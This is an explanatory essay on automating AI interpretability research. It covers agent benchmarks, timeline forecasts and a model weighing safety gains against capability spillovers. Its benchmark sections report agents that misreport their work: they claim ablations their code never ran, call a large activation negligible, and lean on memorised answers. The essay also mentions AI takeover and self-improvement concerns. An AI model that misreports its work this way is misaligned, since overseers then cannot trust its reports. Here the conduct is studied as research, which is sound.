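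Other people worried that if such methods worked, an AI that could interpret itself might also be able to improve itself. In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant thought that using GPT to automate interpretability probably lowered the risk slightly, since it helped people check a system, but that taking people out of the process would be dangerous. The participant also worried that an AGI might improve itself too fast for people to react, even if they were watching. The participant wanted to ban laboratories from using an AGI to examine itself, though not yet.

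This objection applies most directly to a model that studies itself or a copy of itself. GPT-4 was explaining a much weaker model, which revealed little about how to make GPT-4 stronger. A developer could also use a weaker model to examine a stronger one. The forum writer tsogt argues that this is possible because different networks represent the world in similar ways (*A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, November 2026). If so, a trusted older model could examine an untrusted newer one. This would avoid unsupervised self-improvement but not ordinary spillovers, because the developer's staff could still use the findings to build a stronger model.

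### Were the neurons readable all along?

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, including a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019. In the most famous example, one neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated things, cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

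He thinks most of the apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's job branches out during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated.

In the original image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found that 99–100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are still unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and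 what counts as a single job.

If Cammarata is right, AI agents can experiment on a network's own neurons without anyone first training an autoencoder to untangle them. The years researchers spent on superposition would then seem partly unnecessary, which weakens the claim that each step was needed. Cammarata thinks automated research could arrive in time to help with alignment. But his correction came six years after the paper that introduced the circuit, so it also fits Soares's view that fields are slow to replace subtly wrong ideas.

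Other researchers were less impressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda also thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

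Hilton's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%. Researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still know little about how those neurons work together to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. A plan to deceive someone might well depend on such a combination, so a complete list of what each neuron does would not be a reliable way to audit a model.

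Cammarata and four colleagues published more detailed measurements in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in a newer Qwen model and describe what the neurons do. Given only a description, another model distinguished passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off. Replacing the neurons' strong activations with ones predicted from the descriptions repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable.

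Agents can evidently produce much better descriptions than GPT-4 did in 2023, but even 95% accuracy can leave a description too broad. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judging model is wrong about 5% of the passages that make it fire and 5% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, the model would correctly identify 95 that make the neuron fire and wrongly include almost 5,000 that don't. As the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, it is also unclear whether the method works on the leading companies' models, since their architectures are secret.

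### How good are agents at the research itself?

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find which of 131,072 autoencoder features of a Gemma 2 model best represents a concept, such as the Portuguese language. The agents wrote their own test sentences, saw which features responded and compared as many candidates as they liked. The researchers then compared the agents' choices with features that experts had picked. The table shows average scores over 20 concepts.

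| What the score measures | Experts' features | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature responds to the concept, compared with other features | 100.00 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) |
| How well it distinguishes the concept from similar or unrelated text | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) |
| How much steering with it brings out the concept | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |
| Average of the three scores | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) |

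The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right text, but much worse at finding ones that change what the model does. Some of their experiments were clever. For example, while looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 tested a promising candidate on the phrase "Copycat killer". The feature responded more strongly to the phrase than to sentences about cats, so the agent concluded that it detected only the letters "cat" and rejected it.

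Agents also misread their own results. When searching for a Portuguese feature, the same model tested matching sentences in several languages, then chose a feature that responded more strongly to English (4.50) than to Portuguese (3.81). Another agent, GLM-5.2, had to find a feature for clinical symptoms. It chose one with an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and called that activation negligible in its report. A person who checked only the agent's conclusion would have missed the mistake.

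*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested a more open-ended task. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 received a list of the attention heads and other components in a circuit and had to work out what each one did. It proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments to test them, looked at the results and tried again, averaging 4.5 rounds per component. The researchers used six circuits that people had already explained, and used another model to judge whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

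The agent came fairly close to the human explanations, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run experiments. The comparison was also a poor test, because Claude had memorised at least one of the circuits, including the roles of individual heads, and some of the published explanations were doubtful. Researchers had described one head as attending to the previous token, but that token got the head's highest weight in only 42% of 150 examples.

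To test whether the agent was relying on memory, the researchers mixed scrambled data into the experimental results for the memorised circuit. The agent's accuracy dropped sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so it was using the evidence at least partly, although it could apparently tolerate a lot of bad data.

Interpretability tools do not always make AI agents better researchers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that agents gained no clear advantage from activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with written descriptions of activations, which helped agents investigate a model that had been deliberately misaligned. Researchers probably need to design tools with agents in mind, which takes time.

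### What AI labour can and can't compress

Labelling features and running experiments should be the easiest parts to speed up, since agents can do thousands of them in parallel. Agents can also do well at research when benchmarks measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods against ten faults, such as deception and flattery. Its best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, though they had only up to eight hours each, a short time to develop a method. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't help, so a lack of human guidance was evidently not what limited them here.

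Choosing the right concepts is less like this. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), which presents a system for people and coding agents to do research together, says fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius" and tend to pursue whatever improves the score next. Such an agent might have spent 2024 making autoencoders more accurate, as many people did, without asking whether the neurons needed untangling. Cammarata had to question an idea he had helped create, and no benchmark would have rewarded him for it along the way.

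Checking explanations is another bottleneck, because there is often no correct answer to compare them with. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan describes agents that claimed to have tested a model by removing parts of it, though their code showed they hadn't. He argues that automation won't advance the field unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, and that nobody has good tools for evaluating the evaluators. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* is more optimistic that automated interpretability will help with safety, but accepts that it may work only for problems with well-specified objectives.

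Haklay and colleagues tried an automatic check that doesn't need a published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. On all five circuits they tested this way, the experts' groups of similar heads scored higher than the agent's groups did on average. Such a check helps researchers choose between groupings, but it doesn't show whether a group's description is true.

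Researchers may also have to wait for new models to study. For example, they couldn't investigate how a model behaves when it recognises a test until they had models that could recognise tests. Faster AI development shortens this wait, which more safety labour can't do, but it also brings critical systems closer.

Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, describes a more general limit. The effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", the technology needed to divide up their work and combine the results. If current methods allow only 500 agents to do useful work on an audit, a company with 10,000 agents can't finish it any sooner than one with 500.

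Trammell thinks the switch from people to AI could bring a large one-time improvement. New agents can start with everything their predecessors knew, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. He suspects that one Einstein working with one Bohr advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. Shared biases are a serious problem for checking explanations, because a hundred copies of an agent may all make the same mistake.

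An invented audit shows how these limits combine. People alone would need ten years of successive steps to build it.

| Type of work | Years without AI labour | Years with AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling features, writing code and running experiments | 6 | 0.6 |
| Choosing concepts and checking explanations | 2 | 1 |
| Waiting for new models to study | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 3.6 |

AI labour removes almost two-thirds of the lead time, so the serial steps can be shortened considerably. But making the first kind of work 100 times as fast, instead of ten times, would save only another six and a half months. Further gains would have to come mainly from better ways to choose concepts and check explanations.

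### Should people wait for AI labour?

If cheap AI labour is coming, much of the interpretability work that people do now may be wasted. Suppose a team needs five years to describe all the neurons in a model, but two years from now, agents will be able to do the whole job in three months. If the team waits, the agents will finish in month 27. If the team starts now, it will have done 40% of the work by month 24 and the agents will need only 1.8 months for the rest, so two years of human work will save about five weeks. The problem Ord calls nearsightedness strengthens the case for waiting, because the model may be obsolete by then. Waiting also delays any spillovers.

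The opposite conclusion is that checking the AI's results will depend on work people do now. Tan and colleagues could measure how far the agents fell short because experts had already chosen good features. Haklay and colleagues relied on circuits that people had explained by hand. Some of those explanations were flawed, and people needed to understand the methods to notice.

Suppose the agents in the example can't be trusted until someone has built a set of test cases with known answers, which takes 18 months however many agents help. If people start now, the test cases are ready in month 18 and the agents' descriptions are ready to use in month 27. If they wait until month 24, nobody can rely on the descriptions until month 42. Starting the test cases now therefore saves 15 months.

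Both conclusions can be accepted if they apply to different work. Describing thousands of neurons by hand looks like a poor use of time, while building tests and learning to spot an agent's mistakes looks much better. The test cases should probably stay private, because agents may memorise published answers, as Claude did. Hobbhahn and Chan had recommended keeping some tests for deception private too. Some ordinary research by people is also worth continuing in case AI labour arrives late or proves unreliable.

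### Which research speeds up more?

AI labour also speeds up the development of stronger AI. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says automating alignment research is increasingly important if safety is to keep pace. But if safety research starts too far behind, it has to move faster than AI development to catch up.

Suppose critical systems are six years away at the current speed of AI development. Without AI labour, the ten-year audit would be four years late. With AI labour, it needs 1.6 years of research plus two years of waiting for new models. If AI development becomes s times as fast, the wait shrinks to 2/s years, while critical systems arrive in 6/s years. The audit is ready first if

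1.6 + 2/s < 6/s

which is true when s is less than 2.5. If AI development doubles in speed, the audit takes 2.6 years and critical systems arrive in three. If it triples in speed, the audit takes about 2.3 years and critical systems arrive in two. The limit also depends heavily on checking. If AI can't speed up the choice of concepts and the checking of explanations at all, the limit falls from 2.5 to about 1.5.

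Capabilities research seems likely to gain more from AI agents than interpretability will, because it has clearer scores for agents to improve and companies have a strong commercial reason to assign most of their agents to it. Agents that are better at interpretability are also likely to be better at other research. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, the agents' ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with their ranking on a general index of model ability.

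Interpretability also has an advantage over capabilities research, because its researchers can do many experiments on a finished model, while capabilities researchers often have to train new ones. If long training runs are the bottleneck in capabilities research, extra agents might help interpretability more.

The results could still help both safety and AI capabilities. During OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. He may have been thinking of safety, but agents that can explain most of a model's neurons might also help its developer find ways to make the next model more capable.

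Trammell suggests an experiment that could replace some of this guesswork. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. They could do the same with an interpretability problem that has a known but unpublished answer. If the larger groups keep making faster progress on training but not on interpretability, adding AI labour to both would make it harder for safety research to catch up.

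## How the expected date of critical AI changes the net sign

In November 2026, forecasters moved their dates for very capable AI much earlier. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. The estimate was rough, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

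The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has unexpectedly moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they all now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given an AI able to replace the best researchers only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

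Sentinel, another forecasting group, asks when an AI system will be "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". In the spring, its forecasters' median dates were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, so its headline date, the median of these, was 2031. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the group had moved to about 2028 by November. A headline date like this can hide a lot of disagreement. The spring date would still have been 2031 if the two latest forecasts had each been a century later.

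Mowshowitz (2026) didn't move as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. In 2019, Christiano said that making all AI progress 20% faster wouldn't matter much for alignment.

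Wider surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. This was a high bar, since the AI had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts also expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

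That miss was typical, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Over 18 months, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to put more weight on early dates than the survey does, although forecasting 18 months of progress is easier than forecasting when a critical system will arrive.

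In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argued in March that when so many well-informed people disagree, nobody should be confident in either an early or a late date. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, which is close to what a critical system means here. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He wrote this before METR's estimate, which may have changed his numbers, but the year's events support his general point. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. When a forecast can move by more than a year in a few months, it is risky to choose a project that does good only if the forecast is right.

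### A formula for the net sign

A simple model shows how these dates affect the case for an interpretability project that a team could begin today. It is only an illustration, and most of its numbers are invented:

net effect = b × P(T − δ ≥ L) − k × δ × P(T ≥ A)

The result is in percentage points of the chance that things go well. P means "the probability that", and the other symbols are:

- T is the time until critical AI arrives if the team does not do the project.
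- L is the remaining lead time, or how long the team needs to finish its tool.
- b is the gain if the tool is ready in time.
- δ is the acceleration, in months, that the project's spillover causes.
- k is the loss for each month by which critical AI arrives sooner.
- A is the time until the spillover reaches leading models.

The first half of the formula is the safety benefit, which counts only if the tool is ready before critical AI arrives, even after the acceleration makes it arrive sooner. The second half is the harm from the spillover, which counts only if developers have had time to use the finding before critical AI arrives.

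Suppose that δ is one month, k is 0.5 points and A is two years, roughly the lag for induction heads and attention sinks. Two people disagree about the date:

| | Possible values of T | Their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | 1, 3 or 8 years | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Long timeline | 3, 8 or 20 years | 20%, 30%, 50% |

The short timeline gives critical AI a 50% chance of arriving in one year, which is in the middle of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range. The long timeline gives an 80% chance that critical AI is more than five years away, the same as Ord's forecast.

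They are considering two projects. An ambitious project needs five years and adds one point if it is ready in time. A near-term project needs nine months and adds 0.3 points. On the short timeline, the ambitious project has a 20% chance of being ready, so its expected payoff is 1 × 0.2, or 0.2 points. The chance that critical AI is at least two years away is 50%, so the expected cost is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.25 points. The net effect is −0.05. The same calculation gives the other results:

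| Project | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious (5 years, 1 point) | −0.05 | +0.30 |
| Near-term (9 months, 0.3 points) | +0.05 | −0.20 |

Each project does good on one timeline and harm on the other, although both people agree on every fact about the projects themselves.

### Why the signs cross

A later date can increase both the expected benefit and the expected harm of a project. Between the short timeline and the long one, the chance that the spillover has time to matter rises from 50% to 100%, which doubles the expected harm to 0.5 points. The ambitious project's chance of being ready in time rises from 20% to 80%, which more than makes up for the added harm. The near-term project would be ready in time on either timeline, so a later date increases its expected harm without increasing its benefit.

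A useful tool can become harmful when there is more time to use it, because its spillover also has more time to reach the leading models. On the short timeline, there is a 50% chance that critical AI arrives before the spillover reaches those models. In that case, the near-term project provides its benefit without the harm from spillover.

This depends heavily on A. Two years is plausible for a published finding that requires a new model, but much too long for one that speeds up existing models or comes from inside a leading company. If A is below one year, the spillover has time to matter on every date in the short timeline, and the near-term project's score on that timeline falls from +0.05 to −0.20. A team at an AI company therefore can't assume that critical AI will arrive too soon for its spillovers to matter.

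The signs also depend on the acceleration. The table gives the break-even δ, above which each project does more harm than good:

| Project | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 0.8 months (24 days) | 1.6 months (49 days) |
| Near-term | 1.2 months (37 days) | 0.6 months (18 days) |

The signs cross as they do in the example only if δ is between 24 and 37 days. Below 18 days, both projects do good on both timelines, and above 49 days, both do harm on both timelines. Few individual projects are likely to reach even 18 days, since a 10% gain in the efficiency of leading models brings critical AI forward by at most about 19 days. If each project brings it forward by three days, all four scores are positive, and the two people can choose by payoff alone.

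The result may be different for a whole research field. A hundred teams that each cause a small acceleration could together bring critical AI forward by months, but their payoffs would add up too. The net sign depends on the size of the payoff relative to the acceleration. In this example, a finished ambitious tool is worth two months of extra time (1 divided by 0.5), and a near-term tool is worth 0.6 months. A field that brings critical AI forward by more time than its tools are worth does net harm if critical AI arrives after the spillovers reach leading models.

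### Acting without knowing the date

Most people should probably put some weight on both timelines. If someone thinks the two are equally likely, the ambitious project scores +0.125, the average of −0.05 for an early date and +0.30 for a late one, and the near-term project scores −0.075. An even split therefore clearly favours the ambitious project, because its benefit if the date is late is much larger than its harm if the date is early.

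If the two projects cause the same acceleration, they do equal harm, and the choice between them depends only on their benefits. With these numbers, the near-term project is better only for someone who gives the short timeline a probability above 83%. This threshold depends on b but not on k or δ, so people who disagree about the harm from spillovers can still agree about which project to prefer. If the near-term tool's benefit were 0.6 points instead of 0.3, it would be the better choice for anyone who gives the short timeline a probability above one third.

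Ord reasons in a similar way about writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the project keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines. In some of the other cases, direct work on safety is more valuable now because so few people are doing it.

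He also recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for it. He thinks governments and academics hedge too little in this way. People who already work on AI risk may hedge too much, and so underrate projects that need five years or more.

Mowshowitz sets a stricter test, under which a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 might allow or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027. Neither example project passes alone. A research field can pass by doing both kinds of work, which is easier to arrange across a hundred teams than within one.

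A late date also gives near-term tools made for today's models more time to become obsolete, which the formula leaves out. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, its core technology may have changed a lot, since there were no large language models nine years before he wrote. If a near-term tool's value falls from 0.3 points to 0.1 when critical AI is eight or more years away, its score on the long timeline drops from −0.20 to −0.36. An ambitious tool could become obsolete too, but people like Leo Gao pursue full understanding partly because they expect it to survive such changes better.

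### Spillovers that have already happened

The acceleration that interpretability research has already caused is not a reason for a team to stop now, because stopping would not undo it and everyone's estimate of T already includes it. Critics often judge the field by its whole record, including the architectures that induction heads helped inspire. That is a sensible way to decide whether starting the field was a good idea, but a team choosing its next step needs to compare only the future effects of its options.

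Suppose the ambitious project began several years ago. It has already brought critical AI forward by two months, and finishing it would add one more. On the long timeline, those three months do 1.5 points of harm and the expected benefit is only 0.8, so the project as a whole is harmful. But stopping today would avoid only 0.5 points of harm and give up the 0.8 points of benefit, so the team should finish. Any speedup from findings the team has already published also counts as past, even if developers haven't used them yet, because nobody can take them back.

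The time already spent on the project strengthens the case for finishing it. If the full tool needed eight years and the team has done three, L is now five years. Someone who opposed starting the project can therefore support finishing it without changing any of their assumptions.

Past spillovers still matter as evidence. If a team's last three findings all ended up in commercial models, it should expect a larger δ from its fourth. If the team always ignores past spillovers, a ten-stage project could look worthwhile at every stage after the first few and still do harm overall, so anyone deciding whether to begin should count the spillovers from all ten stages.

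### Is a lost month always worth the same?

The example subtracts 0.5 points for each lost month, however far away critical AI is. That adds up to six points a year, which is a lot, and the rate probably isn't constant, because a month is a much larger share of three years than of twenty. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model, in which success rises with the logarithm of the resources spent, suggests that the loss from each month is roughly proportional to 1/T, where T is the time until critical AI.

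If k is 0.5 points when critical AI is three years away, it would then be about 0.19 at eight years and 0.075 at twenty. The expected cost comes to about 0.19 points on both timelines, and the scores become:

| Project | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | +0.01 | +0.61 |
| Near-term | +0.11 | +0.11 |

Neither project now does harm on either timeline, though the near-term project is still better on the short timeline and the ambitious one on the long timeline. Whether interpretability research changes from good to bad with the date therefore depends on a figure that nobody has measured, which makes it less certain than the ranking of the two projects.

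A lost month may also matter less on the very shortest timelines. Mowshowitz hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. If things would go badly in that case even with another month of safety work, k is close to zero. But most interpretability tools would make little difference either, so b would also be small. Someone who holds this view should mostly ignore the earliest dates when choosing a research project and look for ways to make those dates less likely.

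### When near-term tools are steps towards ambitious ones

In the example, the two projects compete, but work towards a later tool sometimes produces an early one. Sparse autoencoders were meant to be a step towards reverse-engineering whole networks, and Anthropic used them in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before anyone had reached that goal.

Suppose a single project produces the near-term tool after nine months, worth 0.3 points, and the ambitious tool after five years, worth another 0.7. If the project still causes only one month of acceleration in total, its benefit on the short timeline is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44 points. Subtracting 0.25 for the acceleration leaves a score of +0.19. On the long timeline, the project scores +0.36. The combined project scores higher than either separate project on both timelines.

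However, each step may speed up AI separately. If together they speed it up by two months instead of one, the combined project scores −0.06 and −0.14. The early tool may also contribute less to the later one than its makers hope. For example, the linear probes that worked best in Google DeepMind's tests did not bring researchers much closer to explaining a whole model. A team that claims to do both kinds of work should be able to say which later step its near-term tool makes possible.

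### Can acceleration make the world safer?

The analysis so far assumes that k is positive. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress usually lowers the long-run risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. If this applied to AI spillovers, k could be zero or negative, and the main objection to interpretability research would disappear.

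If the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in each period, depends on the level of technology, faster progress can make the next few years more dangerous and still lower the total risk, because the world spends less time at each dangerous level. For example, a world with nuclear weapons but no good defence against them might face a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. If it stays at that level for 20 years, the total risk is about 18%. If it reaches a safe level after ten years, the total is under 10%. If no level is ever safe enough, a catastrophe is certain in the end, and acceleration can't make it more likely.

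They also argue that richer people are willing to pay more for safety, because giving up a little consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. Under good policy, risk could therefore rise at first and then fall as technology advances, and acceleration would bring the safer period forward.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit this conclusion to "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up equally. In their example of acceleration that isn't sector-neutral, safety measures improve with calendar time, while a dangerous technology can be accelerated separately. The hazard rate is the technology level multiplied by (1 + t)⁻², a factor that falls as safety measures improve over time t.

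If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^−1.5. The hazard summed over all future time is 2, so the chance of survival is e⁻², or about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^−0.5. This rate also falls towards zero, but so slowly that the sum is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster growth is harmful in this example because safety measures do not speed up with it.

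A capability spillover from interpretability is much closer to this example than to a sector-neutral speedup, because it makes AI systems stronger without giving regulators, security teams or other safety researchers more time. An interpretability result that helps safety and capabilities equally comes closer to being neutral, but even that does not advance the rest of safety work.

Much of the risk from misaligned AI comes from building and using the first critical systems, rather than persisting at a given level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would call this a transition risk, and they compare one version of it to Russian roulette. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing it sooner doesn't change the chance of disaster, and k is zero. If people can make the experiment safer by preparing for it, doing it sooner leaves less time to prepare, and k is positive. Most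 people in this debate believe that preparation helps, which is why they do safety research.

But delay also prolongs exposure to other dangers. Suppose these dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, carry a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe each year, and a well-aligned critical AI would end them. Having it a month sooner would lower that risk by less than 0.02 percentage points. This is much less than 0.5, so k stays positive unless a month of safety work is worth very little or the other dangers are much greater than assumed here.

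In the original example, both projects do good on both timelines if k is below 0.3 points a month. Someone who thinks a lost month does only a little over half the harm the example assumes can therefore stop worrying about spillovers of this size, even without accepting the whole argument for acceleration.

### When safety work matters most

The formula also treats the arrival of critical AI as a single date, although the danger may change considerably as AI keeps improving. Cotton-Barratt describes a "safety tax", which is how much developers have to invest in safety to stay safe while they build more powerful systems. He thinks the tax is low for early AGI, highest for mildly to moderately superintelligent systems, and lower again for strong superintelligence.

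He argues that systems about as capable as people would find it hard to pose an existential threat, because AI companies would have more power than the systems and could look for signs of trouble. By the time of strong superintelligence, earlier systems should have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment. Between these two stages, AI may have automated most capabilities research but much less safety research, partly because capabilities have clearer measures of success. He isn't very confident in this picture, and July's attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can already do things on a scale that their developers fail to notice.

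If he is right, the arrival of an automated AI researcher in 2027 would be the start of the most important period for safety, not the deadline. Researchers would still have some time to finish interpretability tools, with far more AI labour available. If this labour cut the ambitious project's remaining lead time from 5 years to 2.5, the project would have a 50% chance of being ready on the short timeline, and its score on that timeline would rise from −0.05 to +0.25. People could rely on the result only if they could trust the AI systems doing the research, so there is good reason to have near-term monitoring tools ready first.

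The harm from a spillover depends on which months it removes. If it removes a month before AI can do much safety research, the work lost is mostly human. Losing a month in the middle of the dangerous period might be much worse, since thousands of AI agents could have spent it checking their successors. But if each month of that period carries some chance of disaster until better systems arrive, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument implies that moving through it quickly would be safer. Whether to hurry or slow down depends on whether the next system makes people safer as soon as it exists, or only if they have aligned it properly first.

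Cotton-Barratt concludes that people should lay the political groundwork for accepting a high safety tax later, and speed up uses of AI that would help them get through the dangerous period. He thinks they should also continue safety work on early AGI, because that stage comes first and nobody can return to it.

### What a deliberate slowdown would change

The AI Futures Project's and Sentinel's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so putting them straight into the formula leaves out the chance that somebody will. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align an automated AI researcher. They also warn that China could probably steal the recipe for training one, which would make it harder for a single company or country to control the pace of AI development.

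Suppose governments agree on a slowdown that adds three years to every date on the short timeline, so that critical AI arrives in 4, 6 or 11 years. The ambitious project now has a 50% chance of being ready in time. But the spillover is certain to reach leading models before critical AI arrives, so its expected harm doubles. The ambitious project's score rises only from −0.05 to zero, and the near-term project's score falls from +0.05 to −0.20.

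These scores assume that a spillover still brings critical AI a month closer during the slowdown. This could happen if the agreement limits developers' compute, because a more efficient method would let them build a stronger model within the limit. If developers instead have to stop at agreed capability limits until they meet safety conditions, much as Pachocki proposed, a spillover no longer brings critical AI closer. Without that acceleration, the ambitious project scores +0.50 and the near-term project +0.30. People would still have to prevent a flattering but unreliable audit from ending the slowdown too early.

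The slowdown would matter far more than either project. If each extra month were worth 0.5 points, three years would be worth 18. Later months would probably be worth less than the first, but even a fraction of that gain would be much larger than any score in the example. Someone who opposes interpretability research because losing a month is so harmful has a much stronger reason to support a slowdown. If the slowdown limited capabilities directly, much of their objection to the research would no longer apply.
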